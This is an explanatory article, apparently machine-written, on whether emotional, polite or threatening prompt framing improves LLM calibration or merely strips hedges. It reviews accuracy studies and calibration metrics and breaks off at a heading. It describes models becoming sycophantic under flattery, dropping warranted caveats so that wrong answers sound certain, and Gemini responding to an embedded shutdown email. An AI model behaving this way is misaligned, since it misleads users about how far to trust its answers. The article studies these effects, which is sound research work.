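# Emotional and relational prompting: does it improve calibration or only reduce hedging?

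## Calibration, hedging and the kinds of prompt framing

Emotional and relational prompting is the practice of adding feeling, courtesy, urgency or affection to a request for a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, in the hope of getting a better answer. The added words, called a framing, change the emotional or social tone of the prompt but not the question itself. Some people who write this way report more direct answers with fewer caveats. Whether those answers deserve more trust depends on calibration, which is how well the model's confidence matches how often it is correct.

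A tenant might ask a model, "If I move out two months before my lease ends, will I get my deposit back?" The tenant could ask only that, or could first say "I'm so anxious about this that I can't sleep", "If I get this wrong I can't afford the next flat", or "You've always been so good to me, and I trust you completely". Suppose the model answers the plain question with "Probably not all of it. Landlords can often deduct unpaid rent, but the rules vary and your lease may say otherwise. I'm not a lawyer, so consider asking a tenants' advice service", and the affectionate version with "No. Your landlord will deduct the unpaid rent."

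The shorter answer has lost its hedges, the words and phrases that weaken commitment to a claim. An answer with no hedges is a flat answer. Some of the loss may be welcome. The tenant already knew that a chatbot is not a lawyer, and "probably" could go as well if the framing somehow led to better work on the question. But the affectionate opening gave the model no information about what the lease says, so that doubt remains even though the answer no longer mentions it. The tenant cannot tell from the answer alone whether better work justified dropping the hedges.

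Keeping every caveat does not make a model well calibrated. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that people tend to act on a wrong answer that sounds confident and double-check a correct one that sounds hesitant. They also count a model that hedges every response as a calibration failure, because its hedges carry no information.

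### Confidence and calibration

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Confidence is harder to define because a model produces several signals of it, and these may not match.

Stated confidence is the certainty expressed in the model's answer, as a number ("I am 80% sure") or a phrase. Internal confidence is a researcher's estimate, based on the model's output probabilities or on the agreement among repeated answers. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token given the prompt and the tokens already written. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. For example, an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36.

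To measure a model's internal confidence on multiple-choice questions, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, rescaled the probabilities of the letters A to D to add up to one. For short trivia answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true". Users see only the model's wording, not these probabilities. In a toy example from the same paper, the internal confidence is 0.46, but a person who reads the model's explanation puts the chance that the answer is right at 0.95.

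Hedges also convey confidence, but converting them into numbers is imprecise. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and models express doubt, cites studies in which "possible" stood for anything from 17% to 89%. Official scales differ too. "Likely" means 66–100% to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 60–90% to NATO, according to tables reprinted in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022). For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers rate the confidence of 10,000 hedged sentences from 0 to 100, then trained a small model on part of the ratings to score whole sentences instead of relying on a fixed word list.

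A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, so measuring it takes many questions with known answers, and nobody can tell whether the tenant's flat answer alone is well calibrated. Calibration is also separate from accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) elicited stated confidence from 15 leading models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a calibrated-random baseline.

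A further property, discrimination, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. A model that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination. Users can tell from its confidence how far to trust the model in general, but not which answers to check.

### Ten answers, scored

Expected calibration error (ECE) puts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, with bigger bins counting for more:

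$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, given one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets won, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to chance, and 1 is perfect.

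Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers a confidence of 0.9, and four of those are right; it gives the other five 0.6, and two of those are right. Then

$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{5}{10}\,|0.8-0.9| + \tfrac{5}{10}\,|0.4-0.6| = 0.15$$

$$\text{BS} = \frac{4(0.1)^2 + 1(0.9)^2 + 2(0.4)^2 + 3(0.6)^2}{10} = 0.225$$

The six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer wins in 2, so AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. Now keep the ten answers and change only the confidence:

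| Confidence on the same ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on five, 0.6 on five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| Each figure raised by 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.265 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 on all ten | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 on all ten | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.50 |

Raising confidence uniformly does not change AUROC, because the ranking of the answers stays the same. If the model assigns every answer a confidence of 0.6, its overall accuracy, its ECE is perfect, but users cannot tell which answers are more likely to be correct. The bottom row shows the result for the ten answers if the model states them all without hedging and readers interpret that as certainty.

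The Brier score responds to both faults. It equals a penalty for miscalibration (0.025 in the top row), minus a credit for sorting answers into more and less accurate groups (0.040), plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.240). A prompt that raises accuracy from 60% to 80% shrinks the last term to 0.16, which can lower the Brier score even if calibration has not improved. Studies of framing should therefore report accuracy, ECE and AUROC alongside the Brier score.

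Calibration and discrimination can differ in real models. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three confidence signals with statistically indistinguishable ECEs, all between 0.035 and 0.043. Consensus in the model's behaviour scored more than twice as high as verbal confidence on separating right answers from wrong ones, though each signal covered a somewhat different set of questions. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibrated confidence. Its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve, because the model had shifted among a few high values that it used often. Before that training, Qwen3-8B and two other small models stated confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses,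 and their confidence clustered near the top of the scale even for wrong answers. When stated confidence starts this high, a framing has little room to raise it, so a null result on that measure alone would not mean much.

### Semantic entropy

Output probabilities are hard to use with free text because a model spreads them over many wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures how widely the probability is spread over different meanings.

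Their method puts the same question to the model several times, ten in the main experiments, and changes only the random seed. A second model then sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. For a prompt $x$, the probability of a group $C_i$ is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it, rescaled so that all the groups add up to one, and semantic entropy is

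$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_i P(C_i \mid x)\,\ln P(C_i \mid x)$$

When a developer hides the output probabilities, a discrete version uses the share of answers in each group instead. The authors found that it worked about as well. If all ten answers to the tenant's question mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If eight say the landlord will keep part of the deposit and two say the tenant will get a full refund, it is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 0.50. An even split between the two gives about 0.69.

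Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings. Those models date from 2023, but even with newer models the method catches only arbitrary errors. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it in all ten of ten answers, so its semantic entropy will be zero. The method can also make mistakes when it groups answers by meaning. In one case it treated "in 1998" and "on 1 October 1998" as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) also objects that the underlying probabilities can be highly sensitive to small perturbations of the model.

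Semantic entropy measures uncertainty without relying on what the model writes about its own certainty. If an affectionate preamble removes "probably" from the answer but the sampled answers still split eight to two, it has reduced the hedging without reducing the uncertainty. Hedges have to be removed before the answers are grouped by meaning, since "probably Paris" does not entail "Paris". A drop in entropy under a framing is harder to interpret, because the model could have settled on the right answer or could now be giving the same wrong one every time.

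### What a hedge is for

Montaigne, whom Teigen quotes, loved phrases that "mollifie and moderate the temerity of our propositions". He was praising modesty, but people also hedge for other reasons.

The simplest reason for a model to hedge is that it has real doubt. When it tells a tenant "Your lease may say otherwise", the answer depends on a document the model has not seen. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense class this as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity or missing context in the question, and separate it from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a gap in the model's own knowledge. If a framing makes a model think harder, that might close some gaps in its knowledge, but it cannot recover the text of the lease.

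Other hedges acknowledge that values differ. If the tenant had asked "Should I break the lease?", a sensible reply might be that it depends on how much a shorter commute is worth. That question has no correct answer to calibrate against. Disagreement over facts, however, is relevant to how likely a claim is to be true. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a guide for health communicators, lists conflict among people or data sources as a separate form of uncertainty.

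People also hedge to be polite. Ulmer and colleagues report that speakers hedge more with someone of higher status, such as a manager or a teacher. Teigen describes doctors who call a tumour "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and who keep "probably" for when they are quite certain. Patients often recognise this, but those who take the words literally underestimate the risk.

People also hedge to avoid blame. Chatbots have no careers at risk, but their developers have reasons to want disclaimers. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, calls for a concise disclaimer on medical, legal and financial questions, where appropriate. In one example, a user gets dizzy on standing up. The approved answer gives a drop in blood pressure as the typical cause, along with what can bring it on and when to see a doctor. The bare diagnosis "You have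 orthostatic hypotension" is a violation. In another example, about buying a stock, an answer that disclaims expertise and offers hardly anything else is also a violation.

Only hedges that express real doubt bear on calibration, but the same word can serve any of these purposes. A program that scores hedges would rate the tactful doctor as underconfident, so a prompt that removed the tact would seem to improve calibration even though nobody's knowledge had changed. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) tried to separate the kinds by their wording, distinguishing markers that tie a claim to evidence from "performed hesitancy". Across 225 argumentative texts, performed hesitancy appeared at twice the rate in model output as in human writing. But the models' prompt included an instruction to engage honestly with uncertainty, which the human writers did not receive, so the prompt may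 explain some of the difference.

Counting hedges can also miss uncertainty disclosure, which is telling the user what the model does not know, how likely an outcome is, or how far to trust the answer. For example, "I have not seen your lease" contains no hedge word, but it would help a tenant more than an answer that says "maybe" three times.

### Kinds of framing

The tenant's opening lines belong to a larger family. The examples below could all go in front of the same question.

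| Framing | Example | What it may bring in besides tone |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional appeal | "I'm so anxious that I can't sleep." | A cue that the user wants reassurance |
| Politeness or rudeness | "Could you please help?" or "Answer me, you useless machine." | Very little |
| Reward or threat | "I'll tip you $200" or "Get this wrong and I'll delete you." | An incentive that the user will probably never deliver |
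| Stakes | "If I get this wrong I can't afford the next flat." | A fact about the cost of an error |
| Closeness or admiration | "You know me better than anyone." | A relationship, and perhaps an expectation of agreement |
| Command to be direct | "Just tell me. No caveats." | An instruction about the hedges themselves |

Real prompts mix these freely. Some of the rows also arguably change more than the tone. A careful human adviser who learned that a tenant's next flat depended on the answer might well say more about the lease, but the chance of getting the deposit back would be the same. So the stakes can justify changing how much an answer discloses without changing how confident it should be.

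Commands to be direct differ from other framings because they explicitly request less hedging, which is the outcome under study. If a model drops its caveats after being told "no caveats", it has followed an instruction, which isn't evidence of better reasoning. Instructions to hedge can also be useful. When Tao and colleagues told models to hedge if uncertain, GPT-5 mini's wording on a set of hard factual questions became better calibrated (ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.34) and better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.81).

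Relational framing expresses a relationship between user and model, such as closeness, admiration, trust or authority. Its particular danger is sycophancy, in which the model agrees with or pleases the user at the expense of accuracy. However, relational framing does not always reduce hedging. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models 250 trivia questions in several social settings, including employee and boss, suspect and interrogator, and citizen and monarch. In the neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty in either numbers or words, or not at all. Under strict hierarchies, they almost always expressed it, often in both numbers and words. Calibration varied drastically between settings, although the questions were identical.

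The prompts in that experiment also gave the model a role, such as an employee who wants to impress the boss, so the experiment changed two things at once. Two kinds of warmth are similarly confused. A user who writes affectionately changes one prompt, while a developer who trains or instructs a model to answer warmly changes every conversation, including those with curt users. A finding that warm models make more mistakes would therefore not show that affectionate users cause them, and a finding that affectionate prompts are harmless would not show that warm models are.

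### Four explanations for a missing caveat

If a framing does reduce hedging, at least four things could be going on:

1. The model reasons better, gets more answers right, and so has less to hedge.
2. Only unneeded hedges disappear, such as disclaimers and polite understatements, and reports of real doubt stay.
3. Hedges disappear whether or not the answer needs them.
4. Any added text would have had the same effect, and the emotion in it is incidental.

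Better reasoning ought to show up as higher accuracy. It should also leave hedges on the questions that the model still gets wrong.

If a prompt removes only unneeded hedges, accuracy stays the same and the remaining hedges fall more often on wrong answers, so hedging becomes a better sign of which answers are wrong. Developers themselves consider some hedging unneeded. The forum post *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?* quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which classes the model's frequent hedging about its own experiences as excessive uncertainty. It is hard to establish that those hedges are unneeded, because nobody knows the right answers to questions about a model's experiences. This is much easier to establish for questions with checkable answers.

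Removing hedges indiscriminately also leaves accuracy and semantic entropy unchanged, but it makes the wrong answers sound confident too. Calibration gets worse, and readers can no longer use the hedges to find mistakes. This is the dangerous possibility for the tenant, and a user who judges by tone could easily mistake it for an improvement.

The added-text explanation concerns the cause, so it could hold alongside any of the others. It deserves serious consideration because, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn, stated confidence is sensitive to a prompt's phrasing. Some answers are also unstable, such as the arbitrary errors that Farquhar and colleagues study, which can change with the random seed alone. Adding "I trust you completely" to a question changes its tone, length and exact tokens all at once. A fair comparison therefore needs a control prompt that adds about as many words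 without emotional content, such as a sentence about the weather.

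## Do emotional, polite or threatening prompts make answers more accurate?

If emotional, polite or threatening wording made a model reason better, the model would get more questions right. Researchers can test this by comparing its accuracy on the same questions with and without the added words, which doesn't require measuring its confidence. Early tests reported striking gains, but larger ones have mostly found average changes of one or two percentage points, in either direction.

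### EmotionPrompt

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) described a technique called EmotionPrompt in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*. They wrote eleven sentences based on psychological theories of motivation and self-control, and added them one at a time to the end of ordinary prompts. The sentences included "This is very important to my career," "You'd better be sure," and several that were plain encouragement, such as "Embrace challenges as opportunities for growth."

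They tried the sentences on six models, from the small Flan-T5-Large to GPT-4. Twenty-four tasks came from Instruction Induction, a set of simple exercises such as making a word plural or adding two numbers. Another 21 came from BIG-Bench, a collection of tasks that were too hard for most models of the time. They reported gains of 8% on Instruction Induction and 115% on BIG-Bench.

Both figures are relative gains, and both use the best-scoring of the eleven sentences. The averages over the six models show how much that matters:

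| Tasks and starting prompt | No added sentence | Average of the eleven | Best of the eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, human-written prompt | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
| Instruction Induction, machine-written prompt | 48.75 | 48.84 | 52.35 |
| Instruction Induction, human-written prompt with examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
| Instruction Induction, machine-written prompt with examples | 46.68 | 48.41 | 50.62 |
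| BIG-Bench, human-written prompt | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |
| BIG-Bench, machine-written prompt | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 |

The 115% is the mean of the two BIG-Bench gains, 17% and 213%. The 213% gain is so large because the baseline score was 2.39, on a scale where 0 means random guessing and 100 means human expertise. The 8% is the mean of the four Instruction Induction gains, and it falls to about 2% if results are averaged across the sentences instead of taken from the best one. On the first row's tasks, GPT-4, the strongest of the six models, averaged slightly worse with the added sentences than without them (78.96, down from 80.75).

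If a study tests eleven sentences and uses the same questions to choose the best one and to measure its gain, it will find a gain even if the sentences do nothing. Someone who answers 100 true-or-false questions by tossing a coin will score about 50, but the best of eleven such attempts will score about 58.

The number of questions was also modest. *Sticks and Stones* (Joshi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 13 to 20 items. That seems too low, since the task list in the original paper gives 100 items for most tasks and 15 to 25 for only a few.

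Also, not all eleven sentences were emotional. One only asked for a confidence score between 0 and 1. The most effective one on BIG-Bench asked for a confidence score and a brief explanation of the main reasons, then mentioned the user's career. Asking a model to explain itself may well help without mentioning a career.

Li and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common falsehoods. It scores answers on whether they are true and whether they are informative. ChatGPT's answers went from 75% true to an average of 80%, and from 53% informative to 68%. Vicuna, a small open model, went from 77% true to 82%, but its informative answers fell from 32% to 5%. When the added sentence suggested taking another look, Vicuna's answers were 100% true and 0% informative. An answer that makes no claim cannot be false, so a higher truthfulness score does not necessarily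 mean the model knows more. The request for a confidence score had the opposite effect on ChatGPT, whose answers were 94% informative but only 61% true.

106 people rated GPT-4's answers to 30 open-ended questions and scored the EmotionPrompt versions 10.9% higher on average. In one of the two failures that Li and colleagues describe, the ordinary answer used hedges such as "generally" and "may even be", while the emotional one used "completely" and "will not". They suggest that prompt phrases such as "You'd better be sure" encouraged unambiguous language. This is only one example, but it shows that emotional framing can remove caveats even when people prefer the emotional answers overall.

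### 28,000 trials on 2026 models

Joshi and colleagues tested two theories with opposite predictions about accuracy. One predicts that praise lowers it by making a model sycophantic, and the other that threats lower it by acting like stress. The researchers wrote down four hypotheses in advance and gave five frontier models from 2026 questions from four reasoning benchmarks. They ran 12,000 trials with positive framings, 12,000 with negative framings and 4,000 with neutral prompts, using three levels of emotional intensity.

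The models answered 88.9% of the neutral prompts correctly. Accuracy was only 0.04 percentage points higher with positive framings than with negative ones (95% confidence interval −0.34 to +0.42). The interval rules out a difference of more than about half a point. According to Joshi and colleagues, earlier work on sycophancy and stress had reported effects of 2 to 5 points on comparable tasks.

The interval is so narrow partly because each question appeared under every kind of framing. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions twice, once after praise and once after a threat. It gets 870 right both times, 110 wrong both times, 12 right only after praise, and 8 right only after the threat. Accuracy is 88.2% with praise and 87.8% with threats. The difference comes entirely from the 20 questions it got right only once, and its margin of error is about 0.9 points. If the praise and the threats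 had gone to two separate sets of 1,000 questions, the margin would be about 2.8 points, because one set might have been easier. In the real experiment, differences between questions accounted for about half of the variation in whether an answer was right.

Both kinds of emotional prompt scored 1.3 to 1.4 points below the neutral prompts. This is weak evidence that emotional prompts slightly lower scores, because the gap is statistically significant on its own (p ≈ 0.02) but narrowly misses significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested (p ≈ 0.06). *Emotional Framing as a Control Channel* (2025) also found that neutral prompts were generally the most reliable and supportive ones more variable, though its grading covered qualities such as depth and creativity as well as accuracy.

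Joshi and colleagues also ran a control in which the extra text was irrelevant but not emotional. The results fit the idea that any irrelevant sentence is slightly distracting. If so, adding "I trust you completely" to a tenant's question would reduce accuracy about as much as adding a remark about the weather. The team calls this control exploratory because they thought of it only after seeing their main result, so it needs a fresh test.

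Joshi and colleagues conclude that the EmotionPrompt claim "does not survive" their design. It certainly does not hold for the models they tested, but their results are weaker evidence about the models of 2023. A model that starts at 88.9% cannot improve by 115%, since even a perfect score would be a relative gain of only 12.5%. A relative gain of 8%, to about 96%, was still possible, but nothing close to that happened.

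### Six emotions and three strengths

Gains on some tasks and losses on others could cancel out in an average over five models and four benchmarks. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, looked at tasks and emotions separately. They had GPT-4o write short outbursts, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!", to express happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust and surprise. They put one outburst before each question and left the question unchanged. Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 then answered six benchmarks covering school mathematics, general reasoning, medicine, reading comprehension, common sense and social situations.

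Most changes were close to zero. On the school mathematics questions, where the team also ran a fourth model, the models scored 94% to 95% without any emotion in the prompt. Adding an emotional outburst before the question changed their scores by between −1.8 and +0.5 points. The changes varied most on the social questions, which ask about people's intentions and feelings, but no emotion was consistently best, and the same emotion could help one model and hurt another.

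Rewording the mathematics questions themselves lowered scores much more, by 1.3 to 7.8 points. If a test of tone also rewords the questions, researchers can therefore mistake the effect of the rewording for an effect of tone.

Zhao and colleagues made two further checks with medical questions. Emotional sentences written by four graduate students gave much the same results as those written by GPT-4o. Strengthening the wording from "I am sad" to "very sad" and then "extremely sad" made little further difference.

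Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) found slightly better results for positive emotions in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior*. They wrote 17 prompts expressing joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity, rated each for intensity from 1 to 10, and had GPT-4o mini generate 415 more. The same model then answered factual questions, some with a wrong suggestion from the user. Human-written encouragement raised accuracy from 91% to 93%, the largest gain in the study. Joy helped a little, while anger and insecurity made almost no difference.

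These gains are hard to tell from noise. Scores for prompts without emotion ranged from 89% to 93% across the study's comparisons. That spread is wider than the largest gain, and the team ran no significance tests.

Patel and colleagues also conclude that positive prompts make the model more sycophantic. They asked it for feedback on arguments, mathematics solutions and poems, with and without the emotional addition, and had GPT-4o mini pick the more positive response. With model-written encouragement, the emotional version won 73% of the comparisons on mathematics. With human-written encouragement, it won only 48% on mathematics and 39% on poems, so the effect depended heavily on who had written the prompts. More positive feedback is also not always sycophantic, because some solutions deserve it. GPT-4o mini wrote most of the prompts, gave the answers and judged them, which Patel and colleagues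 acknowledge is circular. Still, the study suggests that a friendly prompt could raise accuracy slightly on one task and make feedback less trustworthy on another.

### Choosing an emotion for each question

If fear helps on some questions and hurts on others, choosing the right emotion each time might do better than using one throughout. Zhao and colleagues built a system called EmotionRL to try this. For each training question, they recorded whether the model answered correctly under each of the six emotions, with $r_k = 1$ for a right answer under emotion $k$ and $r_k = 0$ for a wrong one. They then converted the record into a weight for each emotion, where $\bar r$ is the average of the six results:

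$$w_k = \frac{e^{\,r_k - \bar r}}{\sum_{j=1}^{6} e^{\,r_j - \bar r}}$$

If two of the six emotions lead to the right answer, those two get a weight of 0.29 each and the other four get 0.11 each. If all six succeed or all six fail, the weights are equal, so the question gives no information about which emotion to choose. A small neural network learns to predict the weights from the meaning of the question. For each new question, the network picks one emotion, and the language model answers once.

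On five benchmarks, EmotionRL matched or beat the average result of using a fixed emotion. Its gains over the plain prompt were small but more consistent. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that emotional tone carries a weak signal that depends on the question.

But their comparison does not show that the emotion matters, because they did not train a second network to choose among six unemotional sentences. If remarks about the weather also change a few answers, a network could learn which remark suits which question. EmotionRL also needs thousands of questions with known answers, which someone worried about a deposit does not have.

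### Tips and threats

Google co-founder Sergey Brin has said that "models tend to do better if you threaten them". In the Wharton School report *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this with eight additions to a plain prompt. They offered a tip of a thousand or a trillion dollars, and threatened to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy. They also used EmotionPrompt's line about the user's career, an email that warned of a shutdown, and a story in which the model needed money for its mother's cancer treatment.

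Five models from 2024 and 2025 answered 198 PhD-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, each 25 times under every prompt. The team found no meaningful general benefit. On the science questions, only 5 of the 40 comparisons with the plain prompt were statistically significant, and the differences were small. On the engineering questions, 10 of 40 were significant, but some of those showed lower accuracy. The email prompt did the most obvious harm, because the two Gemini models sometimes responded to the email instead of answering the question.

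The cancer story did raise the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash on engineering questions by almost 10 points. But the story also included a claim that the model was an expert and an instruction to complete the task fully, so the emotion may not have caused the gain. Meincke and colleagues regard the gain as a quirk of that model.

Accuracy on individual questions changed far more than average accuracy. Some prompt additions raised accuracy on a question by up to 36 points, and others lowered it by up to 35. The team found no reliable way to predict which prompt would help with which question. Some of these differences may be due to chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 25 trials with the same prompt will typically differ by about 14 points. The experiment included nearly 12,000 comparisons of this kind, so chance alone would produce some extreme differences.

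People who sincerely report that threats work may have threatened a model once and got a better answer. The improvement was real, but they might also have got it by asking the plain question again.

### Politeness and rudeness

*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) reports the best-known result in favour of rudeness. ChatGPT wrote 50 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, science and history, and GPT-4o was given each one in five tones. A very polite prompt might begin "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a very rude one "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Accuracy rose with each step from very polite to very rude, from 80.8% to 81.4%, 82.2%, 82.8% and 84.8%.

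The four-point difference between very polite and very rude prompts amounts to two of the 50 questions. Dobariya and Kumar report a very small p-value for it because they ran the test ten times in each tone and compared the runs. GPT-4o gave similar answers each time, scoring 80% to 82% in every very polite run and 82% to 86% in every very rude one. The p-value therefore shows that the model would probably do the same again on these 50 questions, but it is little evidence about other questions. If two questions change and both favour rudeness, that could easily be chance, since two coin tosses land the same way half the time.

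Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, reused the opening lines quoted above to test GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 questions in six subjects, from anatomy to professional law. They also ran each prompt ten times, but averaged each question's runs before comparing the tones question by question. This treats the questions as the sample, so the results are a better guide to what would happen with new questions.

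In their 36 comparisons between very rude prompts and neutral or very polite ones, models scored higher with the gentler prompt in 27, higher with the very rude prompt in 5, and the same in 4. Across all 54 comparisons by subject, model and pair of tones, only 4 differences were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 3. The clearest effect was in Llama 4 Scout, which scored 1.9 points lower on humanities questions with very rude prompts than with neutral ones. But GPT-4o mini scored 2.1 points lower on philosophy with very polite prompts than with neutral ones.

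Dobariya and Kumar have since tested more models with more questions. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026), a follow-up with the same main title as their earlier paper, repeated a 50-question test on GPT-4o and then used 570 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Two months later, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) reused the 570 questions with an instruction to reason step by step. The last column of this table gives the accuracy of very rude prompts minus that of very polite ones, in percentage points.

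| Experiment | Questions | Models | Very rude minus very polite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dobariya and Kumar, 2025 | 50 | GPT-4o | +4.0 |
| Dobariya and Kumar, 2026, small set | 50 | GPT-4o | +0.4 |
| Dobariya and Kumar, 2026, large set | 570 | Four, including GPT-4o | −5.6 to +0.2 |
| Kumar and Dobariya, 2026 | 570 | The same four, reasoning step by step | −0.8 to +0.7 |
| Cai and colleagues, 2025 | 1,446 | Three | −1.4 to −0.3 |

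When the researchers repeated the small test, the advantage of rude prompts shrank from two questions to a fifth of a question. The simplest explanation for the conflict between the 2025 studies is that 50 questions were too few to establish a general effect. The studies also used different models, but tone made almost no difference to the accuracy of GPT-4o itself on the larger set.

*No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish on five models, each after three kinds of earlier conversation, for a total of 22,500 responses. Polite prompts raised the average quality score by up to 11%, and rude ones lowered it. Courteous or direct prompts worked best in English, deferential ones in Hindi and assertive ones in Spanish. But these results can't settle whether politeness makes answers more accurate, because the score combines eight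 qualities, including clarity, depth and readability, and none of them is correctness. A polite prompt could therefore produce a clearer and more detailed answer that is still wrong.

Other results are just as mixed. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that politeness sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Dobariya and Kumar cite an earlier experiment in which Yin and colleagues tested eight levels of politeness. GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 73.9% to 79.1%, but it was nearly the same for the rudest prompts (76.5%) and the politest (75.8%).

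### Large losses in small models

The 2026 follow-up does contain two effects too large to dismiss as noise. It added two extreme tones to the original five: sycophantic flattery of the model, and threats such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." Flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's accuracy from 70.9% to 60.5%, a net loss of 59 questions out of 570. Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy from 82.4% to 71.2%. Both are small, cheap models. In the same test, the accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash varied by about 2 points or less across all seven tones.

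Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone may change how a model reasons, and that hostile prompts may divert some of its processing to safety checks. They call this speculative because nobody outside the companies that build these models can see how they work.

The losses nearly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step. GPT-5-nano then scored 86.9% with threats and 86.4% with a neutral prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 86.8% with flattery and 88.3% with a neutral prompt. Kumar and Dobariya had also rewritten the opening lines and made them similar in length, so the reasoning may not explain the whole improvement. The rankings changed too. In the first experiment, the neutral prompt was the best of the seven for GPT-4o and the worst for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in the second it was the worst for the GPT model and the best for the Gemini model.

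Some of the remaining differences may come from instructions included in the wording that sets the tone. The rude prompt in the second experiment told the model not to give "any extra text" and to answer "immediately". Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got 25 questions right with the neutral prompt but wrong with the rude one, and in about 20 of these it chose a plausible wrong option, often after a shortcut. On a physics problem about a launch from a moving truck, it applied the standard 45° rule after the rude prompt and ignored the truck's speed, but after the neutral prompt it wrote more than 10,000 tokens of working and got the answer right. The model may have been reacting to the demand for speed, and a polite request to hurry might have had the same effect.

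Writing more did not always improve accuracy, though. The same model wrote 80% more after a polite prompt than after a neutral one, but was slightly less accurate.

### What the accuracy results leave open

There is no good evidence that adding emotion, courtesy or threats to a prompt generally makes current frontier models more accurate. Joshi and colleagues tested frontier models of 2026 and found a slight loss in accuracy, if anything. So when a framing makes a model's answers sound much surer across many questions, the cause is probably not better reasoning. These results concern the tone of the user's prompt, not the accuracy losses that researchers have found in warm models.

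None of these experiments measured calibration. Several required the model to reply with a single letter, so it could not hedge. Li and colleagues asked for confidence scores in two of their eleven sentences, but evaluated only the answers. Both Zhao and colleagues and Cai and colleagues leave calibration to future work. A framing could make a model more or less confident while its accuracy stayed at 88%, and these results would not show the change.

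## What praise, criticism and tone do to stated confidence

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, put praise, criticism or nonsense before questions and asked models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. All three raised the average rating a little and made the ratings track the models' internal confidence less closely.

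### Three ways to compare confidence

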